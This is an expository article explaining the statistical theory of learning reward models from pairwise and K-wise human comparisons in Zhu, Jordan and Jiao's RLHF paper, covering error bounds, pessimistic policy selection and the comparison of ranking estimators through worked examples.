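# Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's theory of reinforcement learning from pairwise and K-wise human comparisons

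## Estimating a reward from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. For a chatbot, the most familiar example, labellers compare several answers to the same prompt. Developers fit a numerical score (the reward) to those comparisons, then train the model to give answers that score well. The method suits tasks where nobody can write down a formula for a good answer but most people can tell which of two answers they prefer.

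The usual example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is OpenAI's 2022 language model InstructGPT. The developers first trained a large language model on text using ordinary supervised learning. Next they built a reward model. They drew prompts from an existing dataset, sampled K answers to each, had a labeller rank the answers, and chose the reward under which those rankings were most probable. Finally, they fine-tuned the language model to earn a high reward, using an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). ChatGPT also relies on RLHF.

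Practice was well ahead of theory when Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), three researchers at UC Berkeley, published *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* in January 2023. The paper examines how many comparisons it takes to learn a good reward, and whether that many are also enough to get a good policy (a rule that picks an action in each state or, for a language model, an answer to each prompt). It shows that they are not, at least for a policy that simply maximizes the estimated reward.

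Zhu and colleagues, who presented their work at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2023, combined three earlier lines of research. Shah and colleagues had proved sharp error bounds for pairwise comparisons in 2015, for the case where every item has its own separate score. Research on duelling bandits, where a learner repeatedly picks two options and sees only which one wins, had produced similar bounds for scores that depend on shared features, mostly to keep losses low while learning. Rashidinejad and colleagues, a 2021 team that included Zhu and Jiao, had studied pessimism in offline reinforcement learning, which means discounting the options that a fixed dataset barely covers. Zhu and colleagues describe their error bound for the reward as a generalisation of the one by Shah and colleagues. Their newer results, on policies and rankings, all depend on that bound.

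### From comparisons to a likelihood

InstructGPT's labellers judged answers by the current prompt alone. Zhu and colleagues therefore start from a contextual bandit, a decision problem in which the learner sees a state s, drawn from a fixed distribution ρ, and picks one action a, which has no effect on later states. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the action is the whole answer.

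The reward is linear:

r_θ(s, a) = ⟨θ, φ(s, a)⟩

Here φ(s, a) is the feature vector, a known list of d numbers that describes the state and the action, and θ is an unknown list of d weights. The angle brackets denote the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists. In a language model, φ is usually the input to the last layer of the pre-trained network. Zhu and colleagues assume that every feature vector has Euclidean length at most L and that the true weight vector, θ⋆, has length at most B, so every reward lies between −LB and LB, and two rewards differ by at most 2LB. They also require the entries of θ⋆ to sum to zero, because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. When each action has its own entry, for example, adding the same constant to every entry would not affect labellers' choices.

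What a labeller does follows the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model:

P(a₁ preferred to a₀ | s) = exp(r(s, a₁)) / [exp(r(s, a₀)) + exp(r(s, a₁))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(s, a₁) − r(s, a₀)))]

The labeller's chance of picking each answer depends only on the gap between the two rewards. With a gap of 0, the labeller is equally likely to pick either answer. The chance of picking the better answer is 0.73 with a gap of 1, 0.88 with a gap of 2, and 0.9975 with a gap of 6. The model allows for labellers who disagree with one another or with themselves, but it assumes an exact formula for these probabilities, and everything below depends on that formula being right.

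For rankings of K answers the counterpart is the Plackett-Luce (PL) model. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the labeller picks the best answer, then the best of those that remain, and so on. Writing a(1), …, a(K) for the answers from best to worst,

P(a(1), …, a(K) | s) = ∏ₖ exp(r(s, a(k))) / [exp(r(s, a(k))) + … + exp(r(s, a(K)))]

where the product runs over k from 1 to K. If three answers have rewards 2, 1 and 0, the chance of seeing them in the correct order is 0.67 × 0.73, or about 0.49. With K = 2 the formula is the BTL model again. Ranking data allow more than one estimator, but the pairwise case contains the main idea.

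Suppose there are n comparisons, and let xᵢ be the difference between the two feature vectors in the i-th one. The maximum-likelihood estimate (MLE), θ̂, is the parameter within the allowed set that minimises

ℓ(θ) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log P_θ(the choice observed in comparison i)

This is logistic regression on feature differences, which any statistics package can run.

Zhu and colleagues judge the estimate by the policy it leads to. The greedy policy π̂ takes, in each state, the action with the highest estimated reward. Its suboptimality is the true reward it gives up on average against the best policy π⋆:

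SubOpt(π̂) = E_{s∼ρ}[r_θ⋆(s, π⋆(s)) − r_θ⋆(s, π̂(s))]

An estimate can be badly wrong about most answers and cost nothing, provided it puts the right one on top. It can also be nearly right about most answers and cost a lot, if it greatly overrates a single poor one. (Developers do not in practice jump to the greedy policy. They fine-tune an existing model, usually with a penalty for moving away from it, and Zhu and colleagues list that gap between theory and practice among their open problems.)

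### The error bound

Lemma 3.1 of the paper states that, for any λ > 0 and with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖_(Σ_D + λI) ≤ C · √[(d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB²]

On the right-hand side, C is a constant that does not depend on the problem, d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. γ measures how informative a comparison is in the worst case, and it shrinks as the range of rewards grows. Ignoring λ, the error falls like 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. Doubling the number of features roughly doubles the comparisons needed for the same accuracy.

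The left side of the lemma's bound measures the distance between the two parameters using the data covariance Σ_D, rather than as ordinary distance. Σ_D is the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ over the n comparisons, and the length of a vector u under it is √(uᵀΣ_D u). When u is the estimation error θ̂ − θ⋆, the square of this length is the average of ⟨θ̂ − θ⋆, xᵢ⟩² over the dataset, which is the mean squared error of the estimated reward gaps on the pairs that labellers compared. The lemma therefore guarantees accuracy on those pairs, and on other pairs only to the extent that their feature differences resemble the ones in the data.

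Suppose answers have two features, accuracy and politeness, and the two answers in every compared pair are equally polite. Then the weight on politeness can be off by any amount the constraints allow without adding to the measured error. Statisticians call such a measure a semi-norm because it can give a non-zero vector length zero. If instead 99 comparisons in 100 differ by one unit of accuracy and the remaining one differs by one unit of politeness, the politeness weight does get a guarantee, but it is about ten times looser than the one for the accuracy weight.

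In the setting of Shah and colleagues, where each action has its own score, the comparisons can also be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each action and a line between any two that some labeller compared. If the graph is connected, the comparisons determine all the scores up to a shared constant, which the zero-sum condition removes. If it falls into two pieces, no number of comparisons within the pieces can determine how the scores in one relate to the scores in the other.

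Adding λI to the covariance gives every direction a little weight, including those the data don't cover, so that the matrix has an inverse. It also adds the term λB² under the root on the right. Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing λ to make the two terms under the root equal, which loosens the bound by only a constant factor. When the data cover every direction, λ can be zero.

The proof has three steps, and it is worth following because the weak points of the bound are visible in it.

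It begins with the curvature of the loss, meaning how fast ℓ rises as one moves away from θ⋆. The matrix of second derivatives is the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ, with each comparison weighted by the slope of the logistic curve at that pair's reward gap. At a gap of z the slope is 1/(2 + e^(−z) + e^z). It is 1/4 when the answers are evenly matched and falls towards zero as the gap widens. No gap exceeds 2LB, so the slope is never below its value there, and Zhu and colleagues call that value γ. A move of Δ away from θ⋆ therefore adds at least γ‖Δ‖² to the loss, up to a constant, on top of whatever the gradient at θ⋆ contributes. (The length here is the data-weighted one.)

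The next step bounds that gradient at the true parameter, where it would be zero with unlimited data. With n comparisons, it is an average of n independent noise terms. Each term is xᵢ times the difference between the observed choice, coded 0 or 1, and its true probability. This difference has mean zero and is at most 1 in size. Zhu and colleagues measure the gradient in the norm weighted by the inverse of Σ_D + λI, which rescales the d directions so that each contributes about 1/n to the squared length. A standard concentration inequality then bounds the squared length by a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/n, with probability 1 − δ.

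Because θ̂ minimises the loss, its loss is no higher than that of θ⋆. The rise due to curvature, γ‖Δ‖², therefore cannot exceed the fall due to the gradient, which is at most the gradient's length times ‖Δ‖. Dividing by γ‖Δ‖ bounds the error by the gradient's length over γ, which is why γ² appears under the square root. The λB² term appears because two allowed parameters are never more than 2B apart.

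Zhu and colleagues add that a lower-bound argument like that of Shah and colleagues shows that the bound is optimal. That seems right for the dependence on d and n, but it may not hold for the dependence on γ.

### The cost of a wide reward range

The printed lemma has γ = 1/(2 + exp(−LB) + exp(LB)), but the exponents should probably be −2LB and 2LB. The proof has 2LB because two feature vectors of length L can differ by a vector of length 2L, and the paper's more general Theorem A.2 also has 2LB. With this correction, the number of comparisons the bound requires grows with 1/γ² as follows.

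| LB | Largest possible reward gap | Chance that the better answer wins at that gap | 1/γ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.73 | 26 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 91 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.98 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.9975 | 164,000 |

Going from LB = 1 to LB = 3 multiplies the number of comparisons required by about 1,800. Any question with one clearly correct answer could produce a reward gap of 6. Gaps this large are inherently hard to estimate from comparisons. When one answer wins 99.75% of the time, a labeller's choice is rarely informative, and telling a gap of 6 from a gap of 7 means estimating the very small probability that the other answer wins.

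The square on the 1/γ factor looks like an artefact of the proof. The proof combines the lowest curvature, which occurs when one answer almost always wins, with the highest noise, which occurs when the answers are evenly matched, although no single comparison can have both. Classical large-sample theory uses the actual variance of each choice and gives a squared error of order d/(γn). The factor at LB = 3 would then be about 405 instead of 164,000, though it would still grow exponentially with the reward range.

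Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, sharpen this analysis and drop the limit B on the parameter. Without that limit, the MLE may not exist. If the more polite answer won every comparison, for example, a larger weight on politeness would always fit better, and the estimate would grow without bound. Li and Xu derive a threshold on the number of responses, which depends on the pairs the experimenter chose, above which the unconstrained MLE exists and is unique with high probability. Beyond that threshold, the sample size that suffices for the best attainable rate depends on roughly how many directions are hard to estimate, whereas earlier results depended on the single worst direction. They measure difficulty by the Fisher information, which weights each comparison by the slope of the logistic curve, so comparisons with near-certain outcomes still contribute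 very little.

To escape the exponential one has to change the problem. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, do so by letting the learner choose what labellers compare. Write R_max for the largest possible reward gap, which is 2LB in the notation above. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, finds a policy within ε of the best one from a number of comparisons of order

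d · R_max⁷ · log(|R|/δ) / ε²

apart from further logarithmic factors, where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions. The algorithm works in rounds. In each round labellers compare answers from the policy in training with answers from a fixed baseline policy, and the policy that results becomes the next baseline. A weak baseline loses nearly every comparison and so teaches little. A baseline whose answers are nearly as good keeps the comparisons on the steep part of the logistic curve. Chen and colleagues prove that when an answer beats the baseline's by no more than 1 in reward, the reward it gives up against the best answer is at most 20 R_max times the win rate it gives up. Each round improves the baseline by a constant amount, so about R_max rounds are enough.

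The result has conditions. Labelling has to go on during training. The candidate rewards must include the true one, and the best policy must not lie too far from the reference policy, the model from which training starts. The main theorem also assumes that the probability of a preference, and not the reward, is linear in known features, although Chen and colleagues extend it to richer classes in an appendix. And a seventh power is steep. At a gap of 6 it comes to about 280,000, more than the 164,000 in the table, while at a gap of 10 it is 10 million against roughly 485 million. (The comparison is only about growth, since the two bounds have different constants and SE-POPO's concerns the loss of the policy, not the error in θ.)

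None of this helps someone who has a fixed set of comparisons and wants to know how good the fitted reward is, as in Lemma 3.1. Exponential factors also remain common in later proofs. For example, *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (2025) has a factor of (3 + e^R)², where R is the range of the reward.

### Fixed features and non-linear rewards

The lemma also assumes that the features φ are fixed and only the final weights θ are learned, whereas InstructGPT's developers trained the whole reward network. Zhu and colleagues say they fix φ for simplicity, and they leave open how to build a valid confidence bound for features that change slowly during fine-tuning.

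Their appendix goes part of the way, with a version for rewards that are not linear in θ. Theorem A.2 assumes that the reward is at most α₀ in size, that its gradient with respect to θ has length at most α₁, and that its second derivative is at most α₂. Gradients of the reward take over the role of the features in Σ_D, and the bound becomes

‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖_(Σ_D + λI) ≤ C · √[(d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + (λ + α₂/γ + α₁α₂B)B²]

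For a linear reward, α₂ is zero and the theorem reduces to Lemma 3.1. For any other reward, the terms containing α₂ do not shrink as n grows. They are also not small, because α₂ is divided by γ, which multiplies it almost tenfold even when rewards lie between −1 and 1. The assumptions already imply that any two allowed parameters are at most 2B apart, so the theorem adds little unless the reward is very close to linear.

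The remaining error comes from the curvature step of the proof. When the reward is nonlinear in θ, the second derivative of the loss gains a term that can be negative, so the loss may not rise in every direction away from θ⋆. Zhu and colleagues show that θ⋆ still minimises the loss when data are unlimited, so the obstacle may be the method of proof more than the estimator. They leave open the problem of proving an error bound that shrinks to zero as the data grow.

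One way around it is to seek accurate reward gaps instead of accurate parameters, which have little meaning of their own in a neural network. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) includes a bound on the errors in these gaps for general classes of reward with values between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared errors in the estimated gaps, summed over all the comparisons made so far, stay below 2e · log(N_R T/δ), where N_R measures the size of the class and T is the total number of rounds. The bound does not require the reward to be linear, and because it is fixed, the average error per comparison shrinks as data accumulate. Like Lemma 3.1, though, it covers only the pairs that labellers compared.

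## Why trusting the estimate can fail, and the pessimistic remedy

A greedy policy ranks every available action, so it can fail even when the estimated reward is accurate, in the sense of Lemma 3.1, on the pairs that labellers compared. Theorem 3.9 of Zhu and colleagues gives a small example in which the greedy policy's expected suboptimality is at least 0.1 for every n > 1. In the same example, a pessimistic policy built on the same estimate has suboptimality of at most C · log(1/δ)/√n with probability 1 − δ.

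### Four actions and one decisive comparison

The problem has one state, four actions and three features. The true weights are θ⋆ = (−1, 0.1, 0.9), and the limit B on the length of the weight vector is 2.

| Action | Features | True reward | Estimated reward after an unlucky comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | 1.36 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

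The first feature could stand for "contains a false claim" and the second for "is polite". The best action is a₄, a₃ is nearly as good, and the rewards of a₁ and a₂ are about 1 lower. Labellers make n − 1 comparisons between a₁ and a₂, and one between a₂ and a₃. In this reading, they compare a false answer with a true one only once, and all their other comparisons are between a polite and a curt version of the same false answer. Only the comparison of a₂ with a₃ gives information about θ₁, the weight that separates the good actions from the bad ones.

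Under the BTL model, the labeller wrongly prefers a₂ to a₃ with probability 1/(1 + e), or 0.27. When this happens, the likelihood keeps rising as θ₁ grows, so the MLE makes θ₁ as large as the limit B allows. If the estimate of θ₂ is correct, at 0.1, the estimate of θ₁ is 1.36, which gives the last column of the table. The greedy policy takes a₁ (or a₂, if the estimate of θ₂ is negative) and loses 1 or 1.1. Collecting more data doesn't help, because every further comparison is between a₁ and a₂.

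Nothing here contradicts Lemma 3.1. The data covariance in this example is

Σ_D = diag(1/n, (n − 1)/n, 0)

so a squared error in θ₁ has a weight of only 1/n. The estimate of θ₁ is off by 2.36, which contributes 2.36/√n to the semi-norm: 0.24 at n = 100 and 0.024 at n = 10,000. Measured this way the estimate converges at the rate the lemma promises, while θ₁ itself stays just as wrong as before. (The third weight is wrong too, but no action has the third feature.)

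The written proof covers only n > 500. It multiplies the chance of the unlucky comparison, 0.26 after rounding down, by a chance of at least 0.5 that a₂ wins more than 45% of its comparisons with a₁, and by a loss of 1, which gives 0.13. The 45% condition is stricter than necessary, since a₁ or a₂ ranks first whenever the estimate of θ₁ is positive. Smaller n can be checked directly. After an unlucky comparison, the estimate of θ₁ can be zero or negative only if a₁ wins at least about 0.8(n − 1) + 1 of its comparisons with a₂, because the estimate of θ₂ is then so large that it takes up all the length that B allows. The chance of this is at most about 2%. The expected loss is therefore at least 0.26 for every n > 1, and the theorem holds as stated.

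### Choosing by the worst case

Zhu and colleagues' remedy, pessimistic MLE, keeps the same estimate but uses it differently to choose the policy. Their Algorithm 1 has three steps.

It first builds a confidence set, which contains every allowed parameter that lies close enough to the MLE:

Θ(θ̂, λ) = {θ allowed : ‖θ̂ − θ‖_(Σ_D + λI) ≤ f}

The width f is the right-hand side of Lemma 3.1, so the set contains θ⋆ with probability at least 1 − δ. The set is narrow in directions that the comparisons cover well and wide in the others. In the four-action problem, it extends about f on either side of the estimate of θ₂ and √n times as far on either side of the estimate of θ₁.

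The algorithm then gives each policy π the lowest value that any parameter in the set would assign to it. Write u_π for the policy's average feature vector, E_{s∼ρ}[φ(s, π(s))], minus a fixed reference vector v. The pessimistic value is

Ĵ(π) = min_{θ ∈ Θ(θ̂, λ)} ⟨θ, u_π⟩ = ⟨θ̂, u_π⟩ − f · ‖(Σ_D + λI)^(−1/2) u_π‖

The first term on the right is the estimated value. The second is a penalty, which grows with the width of the confidence set and with the length of u_π in directions the data cover poorly. (The formula on the right ignores the limits on the length and sum of θ, so it can be lower than the true minimum. The guarantee below holds for either version.)

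The last step returns the policy with the highest Ĵ. The penalty depends on the policy's average features, so errors on different prompts can partly cancel. For the same reason, the algorithm can't pick the best action in each state separately, as a greedy policy does.

Theorem 3.2 bounds the result. For any λ > 0 and any v, with probability at least 1 − δ,

SubOpt(π̂_PE) ≤ C · √[(d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB²] · ‖(Σ_D + λI)^(−1/2) (E_{s∼ρ}[φ(s, π⋆(s))] − v)‖

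where π̂_PE is the pessimistic policy. The first factor is the error bound for the reward. The second measures coverage, and with v = 0 the offline-learning literature calls it a single concentratability coefficient. It involves the features of the best policy only. The data may say next to nothing about some bad action, and the bound is unaffected. Zhu and colleagues note that any other policy can take the place of π⋆ on both sides. If the best answers are poorly covered but some decent ones are well covered, the pessimistic policy will be nearly as good as the decent ones.

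The proof splits the suboptimality into three differences. Let J′(π) be the true value of π minus ⟨θ⋆, v⟩, a constant that doesn't affect comparisons between policies. Then

SubOpt(π̂_PE) = [J′(π⋆) − Ĵ(π⋆)] + [Ĵ(π⋆) − Ĵ(π̂_PE)] + [Ĵ(π̂_PE) − J′(π̂_PE)]

The middle difference is at most zero because π̂_PE maximises Ĵ. The last is at most zero whenever the confidence set contains θ⋆, since the minimum over a set can't exceed the value at any of its members. The first difference measures how far the algorithm undervalues the best policy. The distance from θ⋆ to θ̂ plus the distance from θ̂ to the worst parameter in the set is at most 2f, so by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality the first difference is at most 2f times the coverage term.

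The same split shows where a greedy policy can fail. If Ĵ is the plain estimated value, the last difference is the amount by which the estimate overrates the selected policy, and it can be positive. Bounding it would require the data to cover the selected policy as well. In the four-action problem, the coverage term of a₁ or a₂ is about √n, which cancels the 1/√n in the error bound.

The unlucky comparison also shows how the remedy works, with v = 0, λ = 0, an estimate of 0.1 for θ₂ and an illustrative width of f = 2/√n.

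| Action | Estimated reward | Pessimistic value, n = 100 | Pessimistic value, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1.46 | −0.55 | −0.54 |
| a₂ | 1.36 | −0.64 | −0.64 |
| a₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | 0.1 | −0.10 | 0.08 |

At n = 100 the policy picks a₃ and loses 0.1. At n = 10,000 it picks the best action, a₄, even though no labeller saw it. By then, the comparisons of a₁ with a₂ have shown that the second feature increases the reward. The penalty on a₁ and a₂ stays at about 2 throughout, because the number of comparisons that give information about θ₁ never grows.

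The coverage term for a₄ is √(n/(n − 1)). The paper prints n/(n − 1), a harmless slip, as both are close to 1.

The width matters more. When the comparison goes wrong, θ⋆ lies at a distance of 2.36/√n from the estimate, just outside a set of width 2/√n. A width of 3/√n would include it and lead to the same choices. The theorem's width is far larger. With L = √2 and B = 2, 1/γ is about 288, so even if C were 1, the width at δ = 0.05 would be about 700/√n. The policy would then stay with a₃ until n reached roughly 50 million. The theorem gives the right rate, but its constants are too large to use for setting a penalty.

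Zhu and colleagues also simulated this problem, with n from 10 to 500 and 100 repetitions at each sample size. As n grew, the MLE's error in the semi-norm fell, but the greedy policy didn't improve. The pessimistic policy's suboptimality approached zero. The simulation is useful mainly because it covers the sample sizes that the proof leaves out. It is a weak test of pessimism, since a policy that ignored the data and always took a₃ would lose 0.1, against about 0.3 for the greedy policy. The description of the experiment omits the confidence width and the reference vector, and the result can depend heavily on the reference vector.

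### The choice of reference vector

Subtracting the same v from every feature vector changes all estimated rewards by the same amount, so it doesn't affect a greedy policy, but it does change the penalty. Zhu and colleagues introduce v to deal with features that all actions share. In their example, two actions have features φ(a₀) = (1, 1) and φ(a₁) = (1, 0). They differ only in the second feature, so comparisons between them cover only that direction. With v = 0, the coverage term for a₀ also includes the first feature and grows without limit as λ goes to zero. The bound then guarantees nothing, even though the first feature can't affect the choice between the actions. With v = φ(a₁), the shared feature cancels and the coverage term is at most 1.

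In effect, the algorithm now assesses how much better than v a policy is sure to be. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing v to be the feature vector that appears most often in the data.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao don't apply that rule to their own four-action problem, where it fails. The most common action is a₂, which appears in all n comparisons. With v = φ(a₂) = (1, 0, 0), the vector for the best action is φ(a₄) − v = (−1, 1, 0), and its coverage term is √(n + n/(n − 1)), or about √n. Multiplying this by a width of order 1/√n gives a bound that doesn't shrink as n grows.

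The policy does as badly as the bound allows. If the decisive comparison goes the right way, the MLE sets θ₁ to the opposite limit, −1.46. The next table gives the pessimistic values at n = 10,000, again with f = 2/√n and an estimate of 0.1 for θ₂.

| Action | Comparison goes the wrong way | Comparison goes the right way |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| a₂ | 0 | 0 |
| a₃ | −3.36 | −0.54 |
| a₄ | −3.26 | −0.44 |

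The policy takes a₁ in both cases. At n = 100, where the value of a₁ is −0.10, it takes a₂. So it loses 1 or more every time, while the greedy policy does so only when the comparison goes wrong, about 27% of the time. A narrow enough confidence set would let a favourable comparison affect the policy's choice, but any δ below 0.27 requires the set to contain θ⋆ even after an unfavourable comparison, and for that its width must be at least 2.36/√n.

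The success with v = 0 depends on the choice of reference. The features of a₃ are all zero, so v = 0 makes a₃ the reference, and a₃ happens to be nearly the best action. Subtracting (1, 0, 0) from every feature vector would leave the comparisons and the true preferences unchanged, but v = 0 would then make a₂ the reference, and pessimism would fail. In both versions, the algorithm discounts the single comparison that links a₁ and a₂ to a₃ and a₄, and chooses from whichever pair contains the reference.

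This suggests that it is better to take v from a policy already known to be decent than to use the most common vector. That policy has a pessimistic value of zero, so the policy the algorithm selects has a worst-case advantage over it of at least zero. As long as the confidence set contains θ⋆, the selected policy is no worse than the one that supplied v. With a₂ as the reference, the guarantee is only that the selected policy does no worse than the worst action.

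### How fast any method can learn

Could a cleverer method beat the bound in Theorem 3.2? Zhu and colleagues consider all problems in which the coverage term of the best policy, with v = 0, is at most some number Λ. Theorem 3.10 says that for d > 6, Λ ≥ 2 and n at least of order dΛ², there are features for which every method has a suboptimality of at least

C · Λ · √(d/n)

on some problem in the family. The upper bound for pessimistic MLE has the same dependence on Λ, d and n, so no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor in the worst case. "Constant" here includes γ. The lower bound uses parameters of length at most 1 and doesn't show that the exponential cost of a wide reward range is unavoidable.

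The proof uses a problem with d/3 states and three actions in each. The first action has reward zero, and labellers compare the other two with it. Most comparisons involve the second action, and only a fraction 2/Λ² involve the third. In each state the third action is either better or worse than the second by a small margin Δ, and the learner must work out which. About 6n/(dΛ²) comparisons in each state involve the third action. If Δ is of order Λ√(d/n), that is too few to tell the two cases apart reliably, so any method gets a constant fraction of the states wrong and loses Δ in each of them.

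The ICML version by Zhu and colleagues has a different construction, which reuses the features of the four-action problem. It fails because both relevant weights are positive, so the action with both features is always best and the learner has nothing to find out. In the current version, Zhu and colleagues thank Kihui Lee for pointing out mistakes in an early proof, and their three-action construction avoids this mistake.

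In that argument the margin Δ shrinks as the data grow. Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, hold the problem fixed instead. Their algorithm, RL-LOW, writes the feature difference between two actions as a weighted sum of the feature differences of pairs that labellers compared, with weights chosen to keep the variance low. It estimates the reward gap by applying the same weights to the log-odds of those pairs' observed win rates. It then picks the action estimated to beat all the others, with no penalty for uncertainty. With the problem fixed, the expected loss falls like exp(−n/H), up to a constant in the exponent, where H measures the problem's difficulty and depends on the reward gaps. Chen and Tan prove a matching lower bound. Their worst-case rate is of order 1/√n, slightly better than the √(log n / n) they derive from the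 high-probability bound for pessimistic MLE.

An unpenalised method can do this well because Chen and Tan also fix the share of comparisons that each pair receives. In the four-action problem the share of the decisive pair, a₂ and a₃, is 1/n, which goes to zero. If that share were fixed at some positive level, the number of comparisons between the two would grow with n, and the greedy policy would soon be right nearly always. The majority of those comparisons goes the wrong way with probability 0.27 when there is one comparison, 0.05 when there are 11 and about 0.0002 when there are 51. Theorem 3.9 therefore applies to datasets that grow without adding enough comparisons where they are scarce. Preference datasets for language models may well grow this way, since new prompts and answers keep arriving and many kinds of answer stay rare, but someone would have to check this in the data.

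Pessimism cannot fully make up for missing comparisons. Chen and Tan call a problem consistent if every feature difference between two actions in the same state is a combination of feature differences between actions that labellers compared. They prove that for any inconsistent problem there is a second one, with different true weights, such that no algorithm's expected loss, pessimistic or not, can go to zero on both. A pessimistic policy can still do well against policies that the data cover, as Theorem 3.2 guarantees.

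The other way to deal with a gap is to collect the missing comparisons. Zhu and colleagues point out that the data covariance identifies the most informative pair, which is the one whose feature difference is longest when weighted by the inverse of Σ_D + λI. In the four-action problem, this rule would pair a₁ or a₂ with a₃ or a₄, and a few dozen such comparisons would determine the sign of θ₁.

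## Learning from rankings, trajectories and observed choices

Developers can also collect more comparisons per prompt by having labellers rank several answers. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Zhu and colleagues analyse two ways to fit a reward to rankings. MLE_K maximises the Plackett-Luce (PL) probability of the whole ranking. MLE_2, the method InstructGPT's developers used, splits each ranking into its pairs and treats every pair as a separate comparison under the BTL model.

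### The whole ranking or its pairs

Suppose three answers have rewards 1, 0 and −1. The PL probability of the correct ranking is 0.486, the same as for rewards of 2, 1 and 0. MLE_2 uses the product of the three pair probabilities, which is 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.881 = 0.471. This is the probability that three labellers, each judging one pair independently, would all choose correctly. Their choices would form a loop about 13% of the time, for example if they preferred the first answer to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. A ranking can't contain such a loop, so the product is the wrong probability for a ranking.

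MLE_2 still converges to the true parameter, because it uses the correct probability for each pair taken alone. In the example, the best answer ranks above the middle one if the labeller picks it first (0.665), or picks the worst answer first and the best one next (0.090 × 0.731 = 0.066). The total is 0.731, the BTL probability. The same holds for any pair in a PL ranking, since the other answers don't affect the odds between the two. With unlimited data, the loss of MLE_2 is therefore a sum of pairwise losses, each minimised by θ⋆. This holds even if the pairs are dependent, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

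Dependence between comparisons from the same ranking reduces precision. If a ranking puts the first answer above the second and the second above the third, the order of the first and third follows, but MLE_2 still counts it as one more comparison.

### Two theorems that point the wrong way

With n rankings, and with Σ_D now averaged over every pair in every ranking, Theorem 4.1 bounds the error of MLE_K:

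‖θ̂_K − θ⋆‖_(Σ_D + λI) ≤ C · √[K⁴(d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB²], with γ = exp(−4LB)

Theorem 4.2 gives MLE_2 the same bound as Lemma 3.1 gives for n single comparisons, with the corrected γ and no factor of K⁴.

Pessimistic MLE can use each bound as the width of its confidence set, and the policy guarantee then has the same form as before. The greedy policy can also fail with K-wise comparisons, since pairwise comparison is the case K = 2.

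Taken at face value, the theorems favour splitting rankings into pairs. At K = 9, the factor K⁴ alone makes the bound for MLE_K 81 times larger, and its smaller γ increases the bound further. Zhu and colleagues suspect that their analysis of MLE_K is loose, and the proofs support this. In the proof for MLE_2, the noise and the curvature of the loss both grow with the number of pairs, and the two effects cancel. In the proof for MLE_K, the noise term grows with K, but the bound on the curvature is no better than for a single comparison. Zhu and colleagues treat K as a small constant because people struggle to compare many items at once, and they cite a recommendation of at most seven.

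Theorem 4.3 reverses the order. As n grows,

√n(θ̂_K − θ⋆) → N(0, I(θ⋆)⁻¹)

√n(θ̂_2 − θ⋆) → N(0, Σ⁻¹ E[GGᵀ] Σ⁻¹)

Here I(θ⋆) is the Fisher information in one ranking, Σ is the expected curvature of the pairwise loss, and G is one ranking's contribution to the gradient of that loss. The second variance is a sandwich formula. If the pairs were independent, E[GGᵀ] would equal Σ and the formula would reduce to Σ⁻¹. By classical theory, the sandwich variance can't be smaller than I(θ⋆)⁻¹ if the PL model is correct.

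The information matrix printed in the theorem is twice what it should be because the theorem omits a factor of one half that appears in the appendix. Without that factor, MLE_K would appear to have half the variance of MLE_2 even at K = 2, where the two estimators are identical.

The theorem doesn't give the size of the advantage, but it is easy to calculate when all the answers are equally good. The information in a ranking is then (K − h_K)/2 times Σ_D, where h_K = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, and the sandwich variance is 8(K + 1)/(3K(K − 1)) times the inverse of Σ_D. A single pairwise comparison has variance 4 times that inverse. The next table converts these formulas into the number of independent comparisons equivalent to one ranking.

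| K | Pairs in the ranking | Worth under MLE_K | Worth under MLE_2 | Extra variance of MLE_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 3 | 3 | 2.33 | 2.25 | 4% |
| 4 | 6 | 3.83 | 3.60 | 6% |
| 7 | 21 | 8.81 | 7.88 | 12% |
| 9 | 36 | 12.34 | 10.80 | 14% |

The extra variance approaches one third as K grows. Unequal rewards change the figures somewhat. With rewards of 1, 0 and −1 and a single unknown weight that scales them, the extra variance is 6% instead of 4%. Ranking length matters much more than the choice of estimator. Going from pairs to rankings of four answers nearly quadruples the information per prompt, and switching from MLE_2 to MLE_K then adds about 6%.

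Zhu and colleagues compared the estimators in a simulation with K = 4 and K = 9, drawing the features and the true weights from a three-dimensional Gaussian distribution and varying n from 10 to 500. Both estimators' errors fell as n grew. MLE_K had the smaller error, by a wider margin at K = 9. The simulated rankings followed the PL model exactly, so MLE_K should do better here. Real labellers may rank the top answers carefully and the rest hastily, which the PL model does not account for. MLE_2 needs only the weaker assumption that each pair follows the BTL model.

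### Bounds that improve with longer rankings

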